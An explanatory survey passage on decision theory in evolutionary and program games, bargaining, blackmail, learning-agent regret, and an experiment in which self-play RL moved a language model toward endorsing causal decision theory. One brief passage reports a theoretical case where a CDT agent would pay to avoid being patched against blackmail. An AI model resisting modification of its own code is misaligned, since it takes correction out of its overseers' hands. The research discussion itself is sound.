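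In the token trade, givers resist newcomers if the index is above one half, and keepers resist them if it is below one half. At exactly one half, every strategy is an equally good reply, so the theorem doesn't apply. Full siblings have an index of one half if each child is equally likely to inherit its type from either parent and the parents pair up at random. Half-siblings have an index of one quarter, so keeping is stable among them. If people learn their business values at school, the index for business partners is the proportion who go into business with a former schoolmate.

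The theorem also explains what happened to the UDT players. Their *r* was 0.99 because nearly everyone they met ran their program. But players were matched at random, so the CDT players were just as likely to meet a giver and the index was zero. UDT players' choices depend on how often their opponents share their program, but natural selection depends on whether they meet such opponents more often than their competitors do. UDT players leave themselves open to invasion because they act like homo kantiensis even when the index is zero.

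The theorem is about which behaviour spreads, and CDT and UDT can lead to the same behaviour, so it doesn't show that either decision theory is mistaken. A homo moralis can follow CDT, holding the other player's strategy fixed when it looks for its best reply, but wanting something besides its own winnings. A UDT player who wants only money may behave the same way because it believes that some opponents share its policy.

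Doing what would be best if everyone did it isn't always kind, either. In an example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, two players each choose A or B. If they differ, the A player gets 2 and the B player gets 1. If both choose B they get nothing, and if both choose A they each get a small amount, say 0.5. In a country where everyone plays A, a selfish visitor plays B to get 1 instead of 0.5, and the local they meet gets 2. A visiting Homo kantiensis plays A 60% of the time, because that would be the best mix if everybody used it, and the local gets only 1.1 on average. As in the anti-correlation game, players do better if they can tell themselves apart. If a coin toss assigned A to one player and B to the other, two visiting Kantians would average 1.5 each instead of 0.9.

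### Players who can recognise each other

These results rest on an important assumption, that players' preferences are hidden. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023), a review of the field, reports that people who maximise their own payoff prevail when preferences are private and meetings are random. This can change if people are more likely to meet others with the same preferences, or if they have more information about other players.

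Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated players who have some of this information. Before each prisoner's dilemma, both players receive a signal about the other's type, which is right 90% of the time. Players are FDT agents, defectors who stand in for CDT, or cooperators who cooperate with everyone. Each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. These payoffs are the same as in the token trade, with each $100 converted to 3 points and one point added to every result.

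FDT agents work out that they should cooperate if the signal says "FDT" and defect otherwise. With equal numbers of the three types, the average scores are:

| Type | Score | Equivalent in the token trade |
|---|---|---|
| **FDT** | 6.8 | $193 |
| **CDT** | 6.1 | $170 |
| **Always cooperate** | 3.1 | $70 |

Topper then ran the game with 10,000 agents. In each generation 1% of them reproduced and 1% died, with the odds favouring high scorers, and 0.1% mutated to a random type. FDT came to dominate. It also did well in six runs with random payoffs.

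When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile and spread at the same rate as CDT agents. At about 65%, they eventually took over. The rule for *r* predicts a similar figure. For an FDT agent that sees the signal "FDT", *r* is the chance that the opponent is an FDT agent, multiplied by the chance that the opponent received the same signal. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, this product passes one half when the signal is about 64% accurate.

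FDT agents do worse when they are rare. If they make up 1% of a population that otherwise follows CDT, a signal identifying an agent as FDT is right only about 15% of the time, so FDT agents defect and do no better than anyone else. Topper found that FDT could still take over a population with a large CDT majority, but only because of mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Random mutations keep adding members of the rarer type until FDT agents meet often enough to gain from cooperating.

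Topper concludes that FDT never does worse than CDT and that CDT can't invade it. But Topper's agents choose separately for each signal, and the conclusion doesn't hold for policy-choosing theories in general. If everyone in the population with 99% UDT players has a test that identifies either type with 90% accuracy, a UDT player compares two main policies. Giving only to opponents who test as UDT would earn UDT players $189 each, while giving to everyone would earn them $198, because they would no longer refuse each other by mistake. They therefore ignore the test, and CDT players average $298, compared with about $120 if UDT players used it.

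The policy that earns UDT players the most also lets CDT spread. In this example the spread would stop once CDT players made up more than 10% of the population, because UDT players would then do better by using the test. They would earn more than the CDT players, and their share of the population would start to recover.

FDT wins more easily in Topper's simulation of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where each agent faces a 99% accurate predictor instead of another member of the population. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT took over so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same even when it started with only CDT agents. An agent's winnings don't depend on who else is in the population, so no agent can exploit the cooperators.

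Letting people see each other's preferences doesn't always favour cooperation. In an example from Alger's review, two people fish in the same lake and each can see what the other wants. If both care only about their own catch, each earns 16. A spiteful newcomer, who also wants the other person to do badly, fishes harder. The other person anticipates this and fishes less, so the newcomer earns slightly more than 16. Spiteful newcomers can therefore invade a population of people who care only about their own catch.

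## Opponents that read the player's program

If each program receives the other's full text before play, its move can depend on that text. BOT^X discards the text, so it plays the same way against every opponent. When an opponent uses the text, the player's program causally affects the opponent's move, and this changes what a causal theorist recommends.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which Alice and Bob submit programs instead of making moves. Each program receives the text of both programs, and the programs' moves determine what Alice and Bob get. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. The main example, which dates from the 1980s, is a program that gives if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise keeps.

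Suppose Bob submits this matching program in the token trade. If Alice submits the same text, both programs give and she gets $200. If she submits anything else, Bob's program keeps and she gets at most $100. The matching program is therefore her best reply. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Alice held Bob's program fixed when she compared her options, as a follower of CDT would. In the mirror game, where a player can choose only between two moves, that kind of comparison favoured keeping. Here it favours cooperating by submitting the matching program, because Bob's program is a rule for responding to hers, not a move. DiGiovanni (2023) makes this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, against people who think that cooperation of this kind requires a theory like UDT.

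CDT's advice depends on when you make the choice. An exchange under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* contains a simple example. For $150, you can supply a program that outputs "give" or "keep". An organiser plays it against itself and pays you whatever the first copy wins. A follower of CDT would pay to play, because writing the program affects both copies. They would write a program that gives, collect $200 and profit by $50. But if they were one of two clones already in the game, they would keep. A follower of UDT would give in both cases.

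However, a program that follows UDT gets only $100 against the matching program, which keeps because the UDT program's text is different. The game isn't decision-determined, since two programs that always make the same moves can get different amounts if one of them contains an extra space.

An equilibrium that requires matching programs is also fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI, each with $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both fund the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. But each fund gains 10,000 units by choosing its own streets, whatever the other does. Matching programs would solve this problem, but the funds probably have different code because they work on different causes.

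### Cooperation by proof

In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a way for programs to cooperate without having identical text. Their program, FairBot, gives if it can prove that the opponent will give to it, and otherwise keeps. Two FairBots give to each other, rather than waiting for each other forever or finding no proof and keeping. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S.

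Let S be the statement that both FairBots give. If there were a proof of S, each FairBot would find a proof that the other gives, so both would give and S would be true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove S. Both FairBots find the proof and give, even if different people wrote them in different styles.

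If FairBot's formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never gives to a program that keeps. No program can get $300 from it, so a program is a best reply if FairBot can prove that it will give. A program that follows CDT while it runs will keep, so it gets only $100.

The proofs are hard to find. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, notes that the 2014 result covers only agents written in a special logical language, and considers it hopeless to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. In a 2013 tournament whose entrants could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

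### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate its opponent. If both programs do this, neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's ϵGroundedFairBot (2019) avoids this by giving immediately with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulating the opponent playing against it and copying the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one gives immediately, which takes about 100 levels on average. Each earlier level then copies that choice, so both programs give.

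Suppose your program gives to this copier with probability *q*. The copier then gives with probability 0.01 + 0.99*q*. In the token trade, your average payoff is

100 + 200(0.01 + 0.99*q*) − 100*q* = 102 + 98*q*

dollars. Always giving gets you $200 and always keeping gets you $102. This is the rule for partial copies with *r* equal to 0.99, except that the likeness is now an effect of your program. A causal theorist who is choosing a program therefore has no reason to set *r* to zero.

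The table compares what programs get from the copier with what they get from two earlier opponents. The CDT and UDT programs choose their moves while running, and the CDT program doesn't account for the possibility that it is in a simulation.

| Program | Against BOT^UDT | Against the matching program | Against the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UDT** | $200 | $100 | $200 |
| **CDT** | $300 | $100 | $102 |
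| **Giver** | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| **Matching program** | $300 | $200 | $102 |

The copier responds only to what the player's program does, so its game is decision-determined, and UDT does as well against it as any program can. BOT^UDT doesn't respond to the player at all, and the matching program responds only to the text of the player's program.

Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, roughly that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as if everyone else had conspired against them. Glass reports that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the simulation method to three or more players in 2025. They also showed that the method cannot produce all of those payoffs unless the programs share a source of randomness. Also in 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested language models that write programs for such games and analyse their opponents'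 code.

### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

Glass's own game, from August 2026, replaces programs with short documents in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units to share equally or take. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's document implies. The recipient has no say, but both players in each pair take a turn as dictator, so each can reward or punish the other's document. Each document also plays against itself.

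A player values *v* units at ln(1 + *v*), so extra units matter less to someone who already has many. Sharing lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, roughly five times as much. Glass ran a tournament with nine documents. The table lists the top three and the bottom two.

| Document | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share if the recipient would share with you | 59.06 |
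| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, but not with those who are too generous | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.43 |

When two Mirrors meet, the rule is consistent with both players sharing or both taking, so the text doesn't determine the result. The judging model chose sharing because it judged the document to be cooperative in spirit. Glass accepts that this result comes from the judge and not from the strategy. Two other models matched the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

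Glass then asks which document an author should submit, and answers in two ways. In the first, each author chooses the best document given a forecast of what others will submit. Glass updates the forecast to give more weight to documents that do well against it, and repeats this until the forecast stops changing. In one version, 40% of authors care about their own payoff, 20% care about everyone's total payoff, and the rest care about both. When authors respond strongly to payoffs, the forecast settles on equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and a similar document called Conditional cooperator.

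Even the altruists choose conditional documents. An altruist deciding alone can't affect games between other people, so they only need to consider the games involving their own document. If they submit Generous, the Cooperation coalition takes from it, and the total is smaller than if both had shared.

The second analysis uses FDT. Altruists with the same information and goals will probably reach the same conclusion, so Glass treats them as a bloc making one choice. Glass assigns the whole bloc a document, lets the other authors adjust, and measures everyone's total welfare. Generous ranks eighth of nine, whether the bloc is 5% or 50% of the authors, because other authors respond with documents that exploit it. A bloc that punishes takers makes taking unprofitable, even in games between other authors. Cooperation coalition ranks first, with Chivalry and Mirror close behind.

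Glass concludes that altruists should cooperate conditionally whichever decision theory they use. The theories agree because both are applied to the choice of a whole document, and the document's readers respond to it. If you choose one decision at a time and hold all the others fixed, it is always true that taking gains the dictator 0.68 and that sharing adds about 2.76 to the total. A selfish causal theorist would then always take and an altruistic one would always share, and these two policies scored worst. As in the token trade, CDT's recommendation depends on whether you are choosing a program or a move.

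The result also depends on the nine documents and the payoffs. For any document, someone could write another that recognises it and punishes it specifically, so no document is best against every possible set of opponents. If 60 units were worth exactly twice as much as 30, sharing would create no extra value and the argument for cooperating would no longer hold.

### When each side expects the other to give way

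Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperators and punish takers, but they take from each other. The coalition punishes unconditional sharers for supporting takers, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from those sharers. Each pair of games between them creates about 8.2 units of value, compared with 13.7 if both had shared.

Players in the token trade can also disagree about which kind of cooperation to enforce. Suppose Alice's program gives 60% of the time if Bob submits a particular text that always gives to it, and keeps if he submits anything else. Bob averages $120 by complying and can get at most $100 by refusing. Alice averages $240 if he complies. But Bob could submit a program that sets the same condition for Alice, and if both do this, both programs keep. Oesterheld told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that ways of enforcing agreements often create more equilibria.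 Equal treatment is a natural choice in a symmetric game, but in other games the players still have to bargain.

A good predictor can lose this kind of bargain, as in a number game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each choose a number, and each gets their own number in dollars only if the two add up to 10 or less. The agent foresees that the human will choose 9, so it settles for 1.

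One reply is that the agent has chosen the wrong policy. The human wrote 9 because they expected the agent to give way. If the agent's policy were to write 5 whatever it foresaw, a human who understood this would write 5 too. But if the human wrote 9 anyway, both would get nothing. Suppose the human writes 5 in response to this policy with probability *s*, and otherwise writes 9. Insisting on 5 earns the agent 5*s* dollars on average, while giving way to 9 earns $1, so insisting is better if *s* is above 20%. The agent therefore needs to know how the human's choice depends on its policy, and it can't learn this by simulating only the human's final choice.

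Blackmail raises the same problem. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and an AI agent $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher is good at predicting the agent and releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the agent $50 million, so a CDT agent pays. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher predicts this and doesn't release the virus.

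CDT can lead an agent to reject protection against blackmail. Suppose the researcher makes the prediction from an old copy of the agent's code, and someone then offers the agent a patch that would make it refuse blackmail. If the agent assumes that the copy would turn down the patch, it expects the threat to come anyway. It therefore expects the patch to cost it $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid being patched.

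A policy of refusing blackmail works only if the blackmailer responds to it. dankane pointed out that a blackmailer could likewise commit to threatening everyone, regardless of the chance of success. People who spread ransomware, for example, often can't tell in advance who will pay. Another commenter, pengvado, replied that this strategy is good only if enough victims pay, and that a blackmailer who used it among refusers would start a war and lose it. dankane agreed, but said a committed refuser would do equally badly among committed blackmailers.

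In the virus example, threatening everyone is profitable for the researcher if more than 60% of victims pay, since each payment brings in $100 million and each refusal costs $150 million. Suppose some blackmailers threaten everyone and the rest threaten only agents that will pay. Paying costs the agent $100 million each time it meets a blackmailer, while refusing costs it $150 million but only when it meets one who threatens everyone, so refusing is better if fewer than two thirds of blackmailers do that. If a blackmailer who expects most victims to pay meets a victim who expects most blackmailers to back down, both can be following their best policy, and both lose $150 million.

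DiGiovanni argues that updateless agents face this problem in general. An agent that adjusts to a high demand encourages others to make one, so it has a reason to choose its own demand without considering theirs. If two agents do this, they are back in a game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose each player in the number game must write either 9 or 1. Writing 9 is better for a player who thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will write 1, but if both players think so, both write 9 and get nothing.

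Exact copies that knew they were copies would avoid this, because they would see that they can't both get $9. DiGiovanni doubts that real bargainers' decisions are linked so closely. Even if they follow the same decision theory, they may start with different beliefs, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. An agent that expects the other to give way also has an incentive to make its own decision less dependent on the other's.

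A common proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Facing a demand for 9, for example, you could write 1 with 55% probability and 5 otherwise. The other player then averages $4.95, slightly less than they would have got by writing 5, and you still average 55 cents against someone who always demands 9. DiGiovanni objects that this deters only players who respond to your policy. You can't be confident that the other player will, since you have refused to let your own policy depend on theirs.

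Yudkowsky has suggested that players who disagree about what is fair could make a series of concessions, each leaving both slightly worse off. They would reach an outcome that is a little wasteful but better than a fight, and neither would gain by exaggerating what they consider fair. DiGiovanni accepts this if both players take part. But a player who is confident that the other will back down may refuse, because the other might ask for more if there were no danger of a fight.

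The commenter interstice replied that agents can make moderate demands without reasoning alike. They might read each other's code and see that a high demand would fail, or expect most agents to accept only roughly fair offers. DiGiovanni agreed that both were important possibilities, but answered that reading code can also favour an agent committed to a high demand, since the other side can see that it won't settle for less. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, because fewer opponents will accept an extreme demand than a fair one. That prediction rests on which opponents an agent is likely to meet, and neither UDT nor program equilibrium guarantees it.

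## Which counterfactual learning agents come to use

The agents in the previous sections follow a decision theory that somebody gave them. Many real agents instead learn their policies by trial and error, acting, receiving a reward, and shifting towards whatever did well. Judging what did well requires comparing what the agent did with something else it could have done, so the learning rule relies on a counterfactual, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

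### Two kinds of regret

People who study repeated games often judge a learner by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the single best move in every round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that this definition loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to the learner. It tests each alternative move against what the opponent actually did in response to the learner's real moves, as if the learner could have played the alternative secretly. They proposed *policy regret* instead, which compares the learner's earnings with what the alternative would have earned if the opponent had been reacting to it all along.

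Suppose you play the token trade for 100 rounds against an opponent that gives in the first round and then copies your previous move.

| | You always keep | You always give |
|---|---|---|
| **Your winnings** | $10,200 | $20,000 |
| **Best fixed move against the opponent's actual moves** | $10,200 (keep) | $30,000 (keep) |
| **Standard regret** | $0 | $10,000 |
| **Best fixed move if the opponent reacts to it** | $20,000 (give) | $20,000 (give) |
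| **Policy regret** | $9,800 | $0 |

You can't do well on both measures in this game, because the two regrets add up to about $100 a round however you play. Each round you give adds $100 to your standard regret, since keeping is worth $100 more against any fixed move, and each round you keep adds about $100 to your policy regret.

A causal theorist can accept policy regret here, because the learner's earlier moves cause the copier's later ones. A follower of CDT who looked ahead would give every time except in the last round. Standard regret errs by holding the opponent's moves fixed even when the learner's moves affect them.

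A learner can also lower its standard regret by making the alternatives perform worse. Arora and colleagues say that such a learner is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". For example, if one move always provokes the opponent into punishing every option in the next round, a learner that keeps making that move has almost no regret, because no other option would have done better.

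No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. For example, an opponent might look only at the learner's first move and, if it was the wrong one, punish the learner in every later round. The learner can't know in advance which first move is wrong, and its standard regret is zero because its later moves make no difference.

If the opponent has a limited memory, though, the learner can solve this by repeating each move for a block of rounds longer than that memory and treating the block's average reward as a single result. For example, with blocks of ten rounds against the copier, giving averages $200 a round and keeping averages $120 if the previous block was giving. If the previous block was keeping, giving averages $180 and keeping averages $100. Giving is $80 a round better in both cases, so an ordinary learning rule will now learn to give.

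Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, studied opponents that are also learners. They call a learning rule *stable* if changing the other player's last few moves barely changes what the rule does next. When both players use stable rules with low standard regret, both also have low policy regret, provided that policy regret considers changes only to those last few moves. But low policy regret doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the token trade, a learner with low standard regret almost always keeps, so two such learners get about $100 a round each. Neither has much policy regret, because a few rounds of giving would hardly have changed the other's behaviour.

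### Learners that settle only on ratifiable policies

The copier responds to moves it has seen, while predictors and copies respond to the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its moves. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what standard learning methods do when others respond to the policy, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In one example, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks good. If the car were always careful and drivers knew it, they would cut it off more often.

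The learners are *value-based*, meaning that they estimate the reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, the predictor fills that box with probability *p*. Taking only the opaque box then averages 10*p*, and taking both averages 10*p* + 5. The learner's estimate for taking both is therefore 5 higher at every value of *p*, so *p* falls until the learner always takes both and earns 5, although it would earn 10 by always taking only the opaque box.

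The learner compares actions that it drew from the same policy. The predictor responds only to the policy, so this comparison holds the predictor's response fixed, even though the method doesn't refer to causes.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a learner keeps trying every action, though less and less often, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. If it settled on any other policy, some action would do better under that policy than the ones it was taking, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would move away. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium. In the mirror game, such a learner can therefore settle only on keeping.

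This result need not hold for a learner that stops exploring. The theorem then requires only that the actions it still takes do equally well, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action. Such a learner could get stuck on one-boxing or, just as easily, on a worse action.

If the rewards change smoothly with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may never reach it. In a symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-rated action can't follow this policy, but a *softmax* learner can, because it chooses actions at random, giving higher-rated ones a higher probability. The lower its temperature setting, the less often it chooses lower-rated actions.

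The researchers tested softmax learners on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5 out of 10. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. The researchers ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds at each of many cooling speeds.

Slow cooling doesn't always help. The paper describes a three-action problem in which a softmax learner provably never settles, because its updates push it away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close. Another example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses with the learner's probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The best policy is to make the same choice every time, since every round is then a draw, while mixing evenly averages −3. But a learner that mostly plays rock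 finds that paper does better, and once it mostly plays paper, it finds that scissors does better. Two kinds of learner failed to settle in five runs each, though Bell and colleagues haven't proved that they never would.

These results depend on the learner rating individual actions. According to earlier work that the paper cites, learners that rate whole policies usually converge to the best policy they consider. They learn how well one-boxing does by adopting it as a policy, so the predictor can respond to it.

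### An agent that already knows the predictor

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) tests an agent that compares policies. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a framework for agents that can't assign a probability to every hypothesis. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable one.

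One of their tests is a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor's accuracy *α* ranges from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1. The predictor responds to *p* as in the earlier calculation for Newcomb's problem, so raising *p* from 0 to 1 changes the agent's average winnings by 10(2*α* − 1) − 1 dollars, or 20*α* − 11. This change is negative when *α* is below 0.55 and positive above it, which matches Lewis's threshold for a small prize worth a tenth of the large one.

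| Predictor's accuracy | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| **55%** | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| **75%** | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| **100%** | $10.00 | $1.00 |

The experimental results match the calculation. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes when accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, earning the most possible in each case. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same amount.

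But the agent didn't learn any of this. Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and note that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. The agent compared a list of candidate policies and picked the best. Because there was no uncertainty about the environment, its worst-case rule made no difference, and any agent that maximised average winnings would have made the same choice. The experiment confirms that an agent with the right dependence function one-boxes when it should. The value-based learners have no such function, and the test doesn't show how an agent could acquire one.

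### Learning about the opponent from one's own choice

An agent can acquire a dependence function by treating its own behaviour as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from a group at Google, develops this idea. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and revises them after each observation. The paper's *embedded* agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's policy and everything else, including other players. It revises these beliefs after its own actions as well as after its observations.

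They illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, using the token trade's payoffs in hundreds of dollars. Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely, one in which both copies give and one in which both keep. To evaluate giving, it asks what it would believe after seeing itself give. That would rule out the universe in which both keep, so giving is worth $200. Seeing itself keep would rule out the universe in which both give, so keeping is worth only $100 and the agent gives.

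Now suppose the agent thinks its own policy and the copy's are unrelated, with all four combinations equally likely. Seeing itself give doesn't change its estimate that the copy has a 50% chance of giving. Giving is worth $100 and keeping is worth $200, so it keeps.

Meulemans and colleagues call the first set of beliefs *coupled* and the second *decoupled*. They prove that an embedded agent with decoupled beliefs behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so an agent that models itself acts differently only if it also thinks that its policy and its surroundings are connected.

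One argument for starting with coupled beliefs is that a universe in which two players run the same program is simpler to describe than one in which they run different programs, because the description has to include the program only once. An agent that considers simpler universes more likely will therefore expect some similarity between itself and others before it has met anyone. The Solomonoff prior, a standard way of favouring simplicity, has been proved to always produce coupled beliefs. However, the ideal agents that use this prior are far beyond what any real computer could run.

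The agent's cooperation also depends on its designers' choice to have it treat its own action as evidence. They could instead have had it imagine intervening on its action, as a causal theorist would. They chose the evidential method because it opens new routes to cooperation and because it needs conditional probabilities, which today's predictive models estimate.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct an agent's mistaken belief about how its choice is connected to its opponent's. An agent that always gives never sees what its copy does when the agent keeps. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents' hypotheses include the truth, play in repeated games approaches a state in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs and those beliefs match what it observes. But the agents observe only what follows from the actions they take, so their beliefs about what would have happened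 otherwise still depend on their assumptions. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating counterfactuals always requires some assumptions.

### Training a language model against itself

Language models are trained partly with reward, and a 2026 experiment tested whether this can change the decision theory they endorse. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model, on games against other instances of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, and mutual defection earned 0. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 points, or 10 in some games, and the other player lost 1. Except in the games that offered 10, these payoffs equal the token trade's payoffs in hundreds of dollars, minus one.

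In one of the 32 prompts, two market vendors each decide whether to hold or slash their price, and the model is told that the other vendor has the same weights and is reading the same sheet. The prompts did not contain words like "prisoner", "defect" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. They then subtracted the group's average score, reinforced answers above zero and discouraged those below. Suppose *k* of the 16 cooperate. With the basic payoffs, a defector scores 2*k*/15 and a cooperator scores (2*k* − 17)/15, so a defector always scores 17/15, or about 1.13 points, more than a cooperator. If all 16 make the same choice, they all score zero after the subtraction, so a group that cooperates is reinforced no more than a group that defects.

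As a result, training lowered the model's average reward. A commenter compared this to damaging the model and suspected that subtracting the average score caused it. The reply was that the subtraction mainly reduces noise, and that raw scores would also favour defection on average. All 16 answers come from the same weights, so each answer's score measures how well it does against the current policy, not how well the policy would do if it changed. Bell and colleagues' theorem covers value-based learners, while Kimi's training adjusted the policy directly, but both methods hold the opponent fixed in the same way.

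After Kimi had trained for 70 steps, the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. Before training, its answers other than CDT were mostly FDT and UDT, not EDT. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 of its answers.

They also used DTBench, which has 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory. Training moved 24 answers from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two the other way. Most of the 24 concerned particular situations, such as a predictor or a game with several players. Only three were abstract, as were both answers that moved towards EDT. The evidence that Kimi's position on abstract theory changed therefore comes mainly from the open question.

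Follow-up checks suggest that the new view depends on how the question is worded. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes, before or after training.

In an earlier trial run, the trained model dismissed LessWrong's users as amateurs while explaining why it preferred CDT. The researchers checked whether training had made it hostile to the site and concluded that it probably hadn't. The untrained model made similar remarks when it argued for CDT, and it called LessWrong users systematically overconfident 80 times in 100, compared with 58 for the trained model. Training also had little effect on Kimi's ability to answer factual questions about decision theory, so general damage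 to the model is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear that Kimi adopted causal reasoning itself. One commenter suggested that people associate causal decision theory with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas, so a model that has learned to defect may pick that theory because of the association.

EDT doesn't always recommend cooperating in these games either. Two instances of Kimi have the same probability of cooperating, but each draws its answer at random. If Kimi knew that probability exactly, its own answer would be no further evidence about the other instance's. If it considered every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the other instance would have a two-thirds chance of cooperating given that Kimi cooperated, and a one-third chance given that it defected. In the token trade, giving would then have an expected value of $133 and keeping $167, so EDT would recommend keeping the token.

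The researchers designed the games to produce the effect with few resources, and think it very unlikely that companies train their models on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. They have no estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents, where the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier. They also think a developer might easily override this pressure by training the model towards other views.

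Changing how the reward is assigned could reverse the result. Cooperating loses a player one point and gives the other player two, so it raises the pair's total by one whatever the other does. If each player is rewarded with that total, a learner that treats its opponent's behaviour as fixed would cooperate, because its goal has changed. Another commenter expected cooperation from *evolutionary* training, which makes random changes to a model's weights and keeps the versions that score best. If each version plays only against copies of itself, one that always cooperates scores 1 and one that always defects scores 0, so selection favours the cooperative version even though each player is still rewarded only for its own points.
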